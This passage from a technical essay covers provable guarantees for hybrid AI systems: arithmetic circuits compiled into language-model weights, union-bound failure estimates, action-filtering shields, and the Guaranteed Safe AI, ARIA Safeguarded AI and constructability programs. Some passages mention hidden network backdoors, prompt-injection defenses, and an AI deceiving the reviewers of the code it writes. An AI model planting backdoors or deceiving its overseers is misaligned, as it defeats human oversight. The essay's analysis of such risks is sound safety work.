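| The host keeps its abilities | Tested |

The proofs are ordinary mathematical ones. Sah's scripts check constants and individual cases, but no proof assistant has checked the arguments.

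No theorem combines the results for the proved parts into one about the whole arithmetic circuit. Such a theorem would have to track a number from the tokens through about 40 layers and show that each part receives inputs within its permitted range. Testing every input is impractical because there are about four trillion pairs of signed six-digit numbers. At a thousand sums per second, checking addition alone would take about 127 years.

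The logic circuit has a smaller domain, which Sah could test exhaustively. The circuit evaluates formulas such as "True AND NOT False OR True", each containing three truth values and optional negations, using the usual order of operations. There are only 576 of these formulas. Sah ran each one in three phrasings, for a total of 1,728 prompts, and both hosts answered every prompt correctly. This does not prove that they would evaluate the same formulas correctly after a page of other text, which would change the scale and the positions.

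The theorems also depend on the architecture. In Google's Gemma 4, the upper 18 layers reuse keys and values from lower layers. A logic circuit that Sah placed in those upper layers was right 48% of the time and acted on 30 of 60 inputs it should have ignored. In the first 19 layers, with an adjustment for Gemma's additional normalization, the circuit answered all 64 test formulas correctly and acted on none of the 60 other inputs.

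### Processors in front of the host

For Qwenputer, Agrawal compiled a general-purpose processor into Qwen 3.5 4B. Qwenputer adds 11 new layers before Qwen's own, whereas Sah's circuits run alongside the host's computation in the same layers. The new layers carry out the instructions of a 32-bit RISC-V processor, a standard open design, and can run programs written in C and MicroPython. Tom's Hardware's *AI model gets a 32-bit RISC-V CPU compiled directly into its weights* reports that Qwenputer also runs the game Doom.

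The processor uses Gated DeltaNet layers as its main memory, with settings opposite to Sah's. In the update formula above, $g=1$ means that stored content does not decay. If $\beta=1$ and the key is one-hot, the formula subtracts one row's old content, adds the new content, and leaves all other rows unchanged. A one-hot query reads the row back. Each row holds one byte as separate bits, so BF16 represents the stored values exactly.

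Qwen outputs a request for a calculation in the tool-call format it learned in training, and the new layers generate the response, so Agrawal insists that the processor is not an external tool. However, it is not entirely self-contained. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a driver program has to load software into the processor's memory and hide the execution trace from Qwen's layers. A guarantee about the answers would have to cover this driver.

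All the evidence for Qwenputer's correctness comes from tests, but the tests are good. It passes the official RISC-V test suite, and its output matched a reference machine's at all of the roughly 230,000 positions compared. On sets of 40 arithmetic questions, it scored between 97.5% and 100%. Ordinary Qwen with access to Python scored between 95% and 100%, according to PyTorchKR. Each question is worth 2.5 points, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. Without help, Qwen got only 55% of the large multiplications right.

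The two designs also differ in what starts a calculation. Sah's trigger is a constructed circuit that follows fixed rules about tokens, so one could in principle prove which inputs activate it. In Qwenputer, the trained host model controls when a calculation starts and how the result is used. In an earlier version with a simpler processor, Qwen sometimes did worse on long calculations than it did alone, because it kept rechecking exact results until it ran out of tokens.

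Agrawal also made QwenPU, the processor that needs about 25,000 host tokens per character of a story. It adds a vector unit, which processes several numbers at once. Chawla and Dhiman report that its checkpoint takes up 26.7 GB, compared with 18.8 GB for Qwenputer. QwenPU's published speed comes from a separate program that runs only the circuit layers, so it doesn't show how fast the complete model would be. Another project, dbreunig's *nesformer*, puts the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System into a Qwen 3.5 model. A processor can run any program that fits in its memory, but a circuit with a fixed task, like Sah's, can answer without thousands of intermediate tokens.

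### Training a host after grafting

Neither Sah nor Chawla and Dhiman report training a host model after adding a circuit to it, so it is an open question whether the circuit would survive the fine-tuning that developers routinely apply to language models. In related work, researchers used training to add the program. Vergara-Browne and Soto trained the host itself to incorporate their program, and Weng and colleagues, in 2024 work that Sah cites, connected compiled modules to language models through adapters trained with gradient descent.

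Ordinary fine-tuning of a complete checkpoint would probably break Sah's circuits. Their separation from the host depends on billions of weights that are exactly zero, and an optimizer can change these like any others. For example, one slot turns the circuit off by pushing the gate inputs to around −307, and this slot has to be exactly zero while the circuit is working. If training made the host write even 1% of the full value into it, the gate inputs would shift by about 3, enough to distort the results.

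Freezing the circuit and all its connections to the host would prevent this. The host's vectors could still grow or shrink during training, but the banks of gates tolerate a wide range of scales. Sah normally centers that range using the typical size of the vectors in each layer. When Sah estimated these sizes from the weights alone, the circuits still solved 96.3% of problems in Granite and 97.0% in Qwen. Moderate changes to the host are therefore unlikely to matter much, though the theorems would apply only if the new scales stayed in range.

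The simplest solution is to graft the circuit in after training the host. Sah's automatic compiler produces a six-digit circuit in under seven seconds and needs no training examples, so a developer could remove the circuit before each round of training and add a new one afterwards. The theorems about the parts would still apply if the new scales were in range. The developer would have to repeat the tests of the trigger, the handoff and the host's abilities, because the earlier results were for the old host.

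## What a mixed system can guarantee as a whole

Someone who has added a correct circuit to a language model still has to find out how often the whole system will be wrong. Suppose a user asks an assistant for the total of an invoice. The request may fail to reach the exact part in the right form (a routing failure), the exact part may miscalculate, or the learned part may misuse a correct result. If none of these happens, the answer is right, so

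$$P(\text{system fails})\le P(\text{routing fails})+P(\text{exact part fails})+P(\text{result misused})$$

This is the union bound, and it holds even if the failures tend to occur together, because adding the probabilities then only counts some cases more than once. If the exact part is proved correct in the arithmetic that actually runs, the middle term is zero. The other two terms usually have to come from tests.

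### From test counts to a bound

If every input fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent inputs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. After a test without failures, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have given such a result less than 5% of the time. The rates that remain satisfy

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Sah's circuits never switched on by mistake in 11,134 trials, so the 95% upper confidence limit on their false trigger rate is about 0.027%. A service that handles a million such inputs a day could still have up to about 270 false triggers daily.

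The formula assumes independent trials, but inputs of the same kind often fail together. An earlier version of the trigger, for example, failed on all 50 expressions with a single dollar sign. The 10,534 inputs for the arithmetic trigger came from 17 categories, six of real text and eleven of near misses. If all inputs in a category succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 17 trials and the limit would be 16%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested, so the trigger could fail on every input from an eighteenth category without contradicting the result.

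For the circuit in Qwen, the counts give these limits, assuming independence:

| Possible failure | Evidence | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit acts on other text | 0 of 11,134 | 0.027% |
| Circuit miscalculates, if only tested | 0 of 1,200 | 0.25% |
| Circuit miscalculates, if proved correct | Proof | 0 |
| Host misuses a result inside a sentence | 0 of 50 | 5.8% |

The limits add up to 6.1% without a proof of the whole circuit and 5.8% with one. A proof would hardly change what a developer could promise users, because the test of the last step is so small. If the host used 10,000 results without a failure, the totals would be 0.31% and 0.06%, and the proof would make a large difference. All these totals leave out cases where the circuit should switch on but doesn't, such as "888+-25=", so the real limits are higher.

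If two limits each hold with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, one can use 97.5% for each, which replaces $3/n$ with about $3.7/n$.

Errors add up over long tasks too. If each calculation fails at most 0.06% of the time, a task with 100 calculations fails at most 6% of the time.

Redundancy can reduce the total failure rate, but only under the stronger assumption that the components fail independently. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule that if two such components each fail at most once in $n$ cases, they fail together at most once in $n^2$ cases. Two calculators that each fail once in a thousand cases would then fail together once in a million. But if the same language model copies the invoice amounts into both, a copying mistake affects both, and the two calculators agree on the wrong total.

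Engineers often combine guarantees through *assume-guarantee* reasoning. Each part has a contract stating what it guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Two parts fit together if the first one's guarantee implies the second one's assumptions. An exact adder assumes that it receives the right two numbers, which a learned model can supply only with some probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes such contracts for agents based on language models, and warns that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine them.

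### Filtering every action

In the mixed systems described so far, a learned model calls an exact part and controls how the answer is used, so a proof about the exact part doesn't limit the model's other behavior. In *shielding*, the learned part instead proposes actions, and an exact part, the shield, blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues described this for reinforcement learning in 2018.

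Suppose a taxi has a 10-unit fuel tank, burns one unit per move, and must never run out of fuel on the road. The shield allows a move only if the fuel left afterward will be at least the distance to the filling station. If the taxi starts with enough fuel to reach the station, it always has a permitted move, because driving toward the station lowers both the fuel and the distance by one. The taxi can therefore always get back to refuel, whatever moves the network proposes.

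For other problems, a computer can find the safe states automatically. It starts with all states that don't violate the requirement. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. If $W$ is the set that remains, the shield uses the rule

$$\text{allowed}(s)=\{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ is in } W\}$$

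Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, so a system that starts in $W$ never has to leave it.

Because the proof uses no facts about the network, it holds for a network of any size, after further training, and even for a network from an untrusted source. The last case matters because Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

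A shield can guarantee that something never happens if it checks every action before the action takes effect. It can stop an agent from paying more than a set amount without approval, or from deleting a file before backing it up. Blocking actions can't guarantee that something useful eventually happens, so the shielded taxi may drive back and forth near the station forever. *MENTOR* (2026), which compares shields for language-model agents, includes a partial remedy among its criteria: a shield can keep track of open duties and stop the agent from ending the task before fulfilling them, though the agent may still never fulfill them.

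Doing nothing isn't always a safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in flight when a shield rejects its next maneuver, so the system needs a backup controller, and the proof has to cover both that controller and the switch to it.

*VeriGuard* (2025) applies a filter of this kind to language-model agents. It formally checks both the policies an agent generates and the agent's actions against safety specifications set in advance. On three benchmarks, which include prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) and unauthorized data access, the share of successful attacks fell to nearly zero, while the agents still completed most of their tasks. The formal check covers every action that the specifications describe, but the low attack rate is a test result, not a guarantee, because an attack can also do harm that no specification mentions.

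Some shields use another language model to judge whether an action complies with the rules. MENTOR distinguishes these from shields that decide deterministically. A language model may be the only practical option when the decision depends on the meaning of a text, but it can make mistakes, so its failure rate becomes another term in the union bound.

### Why a shield needs a world model

The taxi's shield relies on a map and a rule about fuel. If a road is closed, the station may be 7 moves away when the map shows 3. The shield will then let the taxi run out of fuel, even though the shield's proof contains no mistake. The probabilities that Gross computed for written policies depend on the environment model in the same way.

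A designer can allow for some uncertainty by modeling more possibilities than are likely to occur, though a very cautious model can make a system safe but nearly useless. Suppose a move may burn one or two units of fuel. The shield must then require two units for each cell between the taxi and the station. With a full tank, the taxi could previously go five cells from the station and return. Now it can go only three, even if every move actually burns one unit.

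Claims about only the network's inputs and outputs don't require a world model. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI* that such claims are enough for some properties, such as robustness to small changes in the input, but not for any physical kind of safety. A proof that the taxi never hits a pedestrian, for example, needs a mathematical description of streets and people.

### Properties without a formal definition

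A common objection is that the most important properties of a language model, such as honesty and harmlessness, have no formal specification. Without one, no one can prove that a model has these properties, and a shield has no rule to enforce.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to formalize in general, but cite existing proposals for defining harm and causation mathematically. For a particular use, a narrower definition may be enough. They also suggest checking a system against several specifications at once, or against a probability distribution over specifications, so that less depends on one imperfect specification. This helps if the specifications have different flaws, but if all of them leave out the same kind of harm, a system can satisfy every one and still cause that harm.

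Language models can also help write specifications. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use a language model to translate written policies into Cedar, a formal policy language, and a critic based on a language model to review the result. This reduces the work of writing rules by hand. Verification can then prove properties of the Cedar rules, but no proof can show that the rules match the original text. For example, if a policy says that employees may see "their own records", somebody still has to decide whether a manager's own records include the team's.

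The replies only partly address honesty. A program can check that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the source, or that every total in a report matches the calculator's result. These guarantees are useful, but a summary made entirely of accurate quotations can still mislead by what it leaves out. Such guarantees cover only the parts of honesty that someone has defined.

### Ordinary code as a tool

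Another objection is that a language model can call a verified program instead of running the same computation in its weights. Sah tested a Python router that recognizes a calculation and solves it outside the model. The router got every problem right, added no weights and left the model's scores on ordinary language tasks unchanged. Neither of Sah's grafts was quite as accurate, and both need extra memory.

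The union bound has the same three terms for both designs, since an external program must also receive the right numbers and the model must use the result correctly. The exact part is easier to guarantee in ordinary code, because integer arithmetic in Python doesn't round or depend on a number format like BF16.

Sah's reason for computing in the weights is that tools pause the model's text generation and depend on software around it, while a graft can calculate in the middle of a sentence without that software. This advantage is smaller in practice, because the version that avoids nearly doubling Granite's memory use requires special software for the circuit, and Qwenputer needs a driver program. The case for constructed weights is stronger where a network is required anyway.

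Verifying code is also becoming much less laborious. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 by hand had taken 20 person-years. The new proofs cover particular security properties rather than everything a library should do, and some hold only for inputs up to a set size. Still, nobody has verified constructed networks on a comparable scale. For a calculator or a file system, verified code is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants a guarantee.

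### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for such guarantees. A *Guaranteed Safe AI* system has a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that world model. The verifier may prove this for all inputs or give an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The framework also allows estimates of this limit that become reliable only as computation increases.

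A trained network meets the definition if the verifier can handle it or if it is behind a shield. A constructed network meets it only together with a specification and a model of its surroundings.

A simple example shows how a verifier can prove a probability. Suppose a controller keeps a vehicle away from a ledge. Each step takes it one meter further away with probability 2/3, but wind pushes it one meter closer with probability 1/3. Give each distance $d$ the value $V(d)=2^{-d}$. The average value after one step is

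$$\tfrac13\cdot 2^{-(d-1)}+\tfrac23\cdot 2^{-(d+1)}=2^{-d}$$

so on average $V$ stays the same. At the ledge, $V$ is 1. A standard theorem says that a non-negative quantity that doesn't increase on average reaches 1 with a probability no larger than its starting value. From ten meters away, the vehicle therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of ever reaching the ledge.

Such a function is a *certificate*. As in TorchLean, an untrusted program can search for it and a trusted one can check it. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the wind is. If the wind prevails 40% of the time instead of a third, the risk is 1.7%, about 18 times as high.

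Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. In one of their examples, an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But the formula above gives a 95% upper limit of three per million miles, and a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. Conditions may also change, for example if human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. A world model would have to include that reaction too, but its assumptions would at least be explicit, so people could question them.

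Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI safety center CeSIA, criticize plans of this kind because a proof is reliable only if its model of the world is extremely detailed and accurate. The taxi and ledge examples support their point. The objection is weaker for software, whose surroundings are mostly other programs with precise rules. A proof about a firewall needs a model of network traffic and of the processor, but not of how pedestrians behave.

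### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its first director, Dalrymple, originally proposed a *gatekeeper*, a system that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed limits. AI models would help experts build the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a network that is easy to verify. A separately verified program would check the proofs.

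The plan answered three expected criticisms, each with a demonstration:

| Criticism | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications |
| A provably safe AI could not compete | A learned controller with proved safety limits that also outperforms ordinary ones, in simulation |
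| Nobody would use it | An organization that uses such a system in practice |

Dalrymple also hoped for an international agreement to use powerful AI only inside such systems. He argued that countries would have an incentive to agree if the method could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and meanwhile provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

ARIA has since dropped part of the plan. It stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple explained that a dedicated team seemed much less valuable because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the same abilities. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen.

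The revised plan is from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, program director Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone to tools for modeling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American program, HACMS, showed that formally verified components could withstand sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

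ARIA was still accepting proposals in November 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page calls for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which teams build in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, each team can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million. For the mathematical work, ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists research on certificates like the one for the ledge as active and a project on verifying neural networks through tensor contraction as closed. The program is due to end in late 2027.

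The changes weaken the original case for gatekeepers, because ARIA cancelled the machine learning part before it could show, as intended, that a provably safe controller could compete with ordinary ones. Learned controllers remain part of the later plans, and Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, an arrangement that closely resembles shielding. But for now the program mostly funds proofs about software that AI helps to write, the alternative to constructed networks described above.

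Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people need better ways to examine. Ammann also notes that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. A trusted checker can reject a false proof, but it can't detect a convenient gap in a specification that an AI has suggested.

### Constructability

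In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon proposed *constructability*, which goes further in replacing trained networks. Language models would write an AI system as readable code, and people and other AI models would review every change, as programmers do in large software projects. Small trained networks could handle tasks that are hard to program. The powerful AI that writes the code would stay in a laboratory, and only the reviewed system would leave it.

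They ask for code that people can understand, not for proofs, and estimate that writing readable code is orders of magnitude easier than proving it correct. Anthropic's results narrow that gap for ordinary libraries. Reading code also gives a weaker guarantee, since a reviewer can overlook an error. (The program in TracrBench that counts 4 as a prime number is short and readable.)

Segerie and Gédéon's best example is the chess program Stockfish. It gained more than 700 rating points while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines, and it was already better than any human before it used deep learning. But Stockfish adopted deep learning in 2020, so even this example doesn't show that plain code can match deep learning. They think the central open question is whether any readable system could match AlphaZero at Go, or even GPT-2 at language.

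They also built a prototype that recognizes flowers. Small networks detect parts such as petals, leaves and stems, and another network combines the results. On a test where guessing would give 50%, the prototype was right 76% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary trained network of similar size. Replacing the petal detector with a separately trained one did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which suggests that people could review and improve such parts one at a time. However, the available AI models were too unreliable to sort the training images, so people sorted them by hand.

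Errors accumulate across the parts of a system. The detectors for flower heads, leaves and stems were right about 85%, 90% and 90% of the time, so their error rates add up to about 35%. The complete prototype was wrong 24% of the time. The union bound doesn't strictly apply here, because the detectors were tested on their own images, but it shows why a system made of many imperfect parts needs each part to be very accurate.

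Segerie and Gédéon consider their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility. The plan requires an international agreement to keep powerful AI inside laboratories, and they call such coordination very unstable. It also assumes that the AI writing the code isn't skillfully deceiving its reviewers. They know of no way to rule out such deception by a general superhuman system except formal proofs in very large simulations, which would again require a world model.

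Language models have become much better programmers since then. Their Python programs solved nearly all the held-out levels of Lehmann's puzzle games, but those games have exact rules. The networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote did far worse than a trained network at recognizing handwritten digits. A mixed system still needs a trained part to recognize images, and that part's error rate has to be measured with tests.
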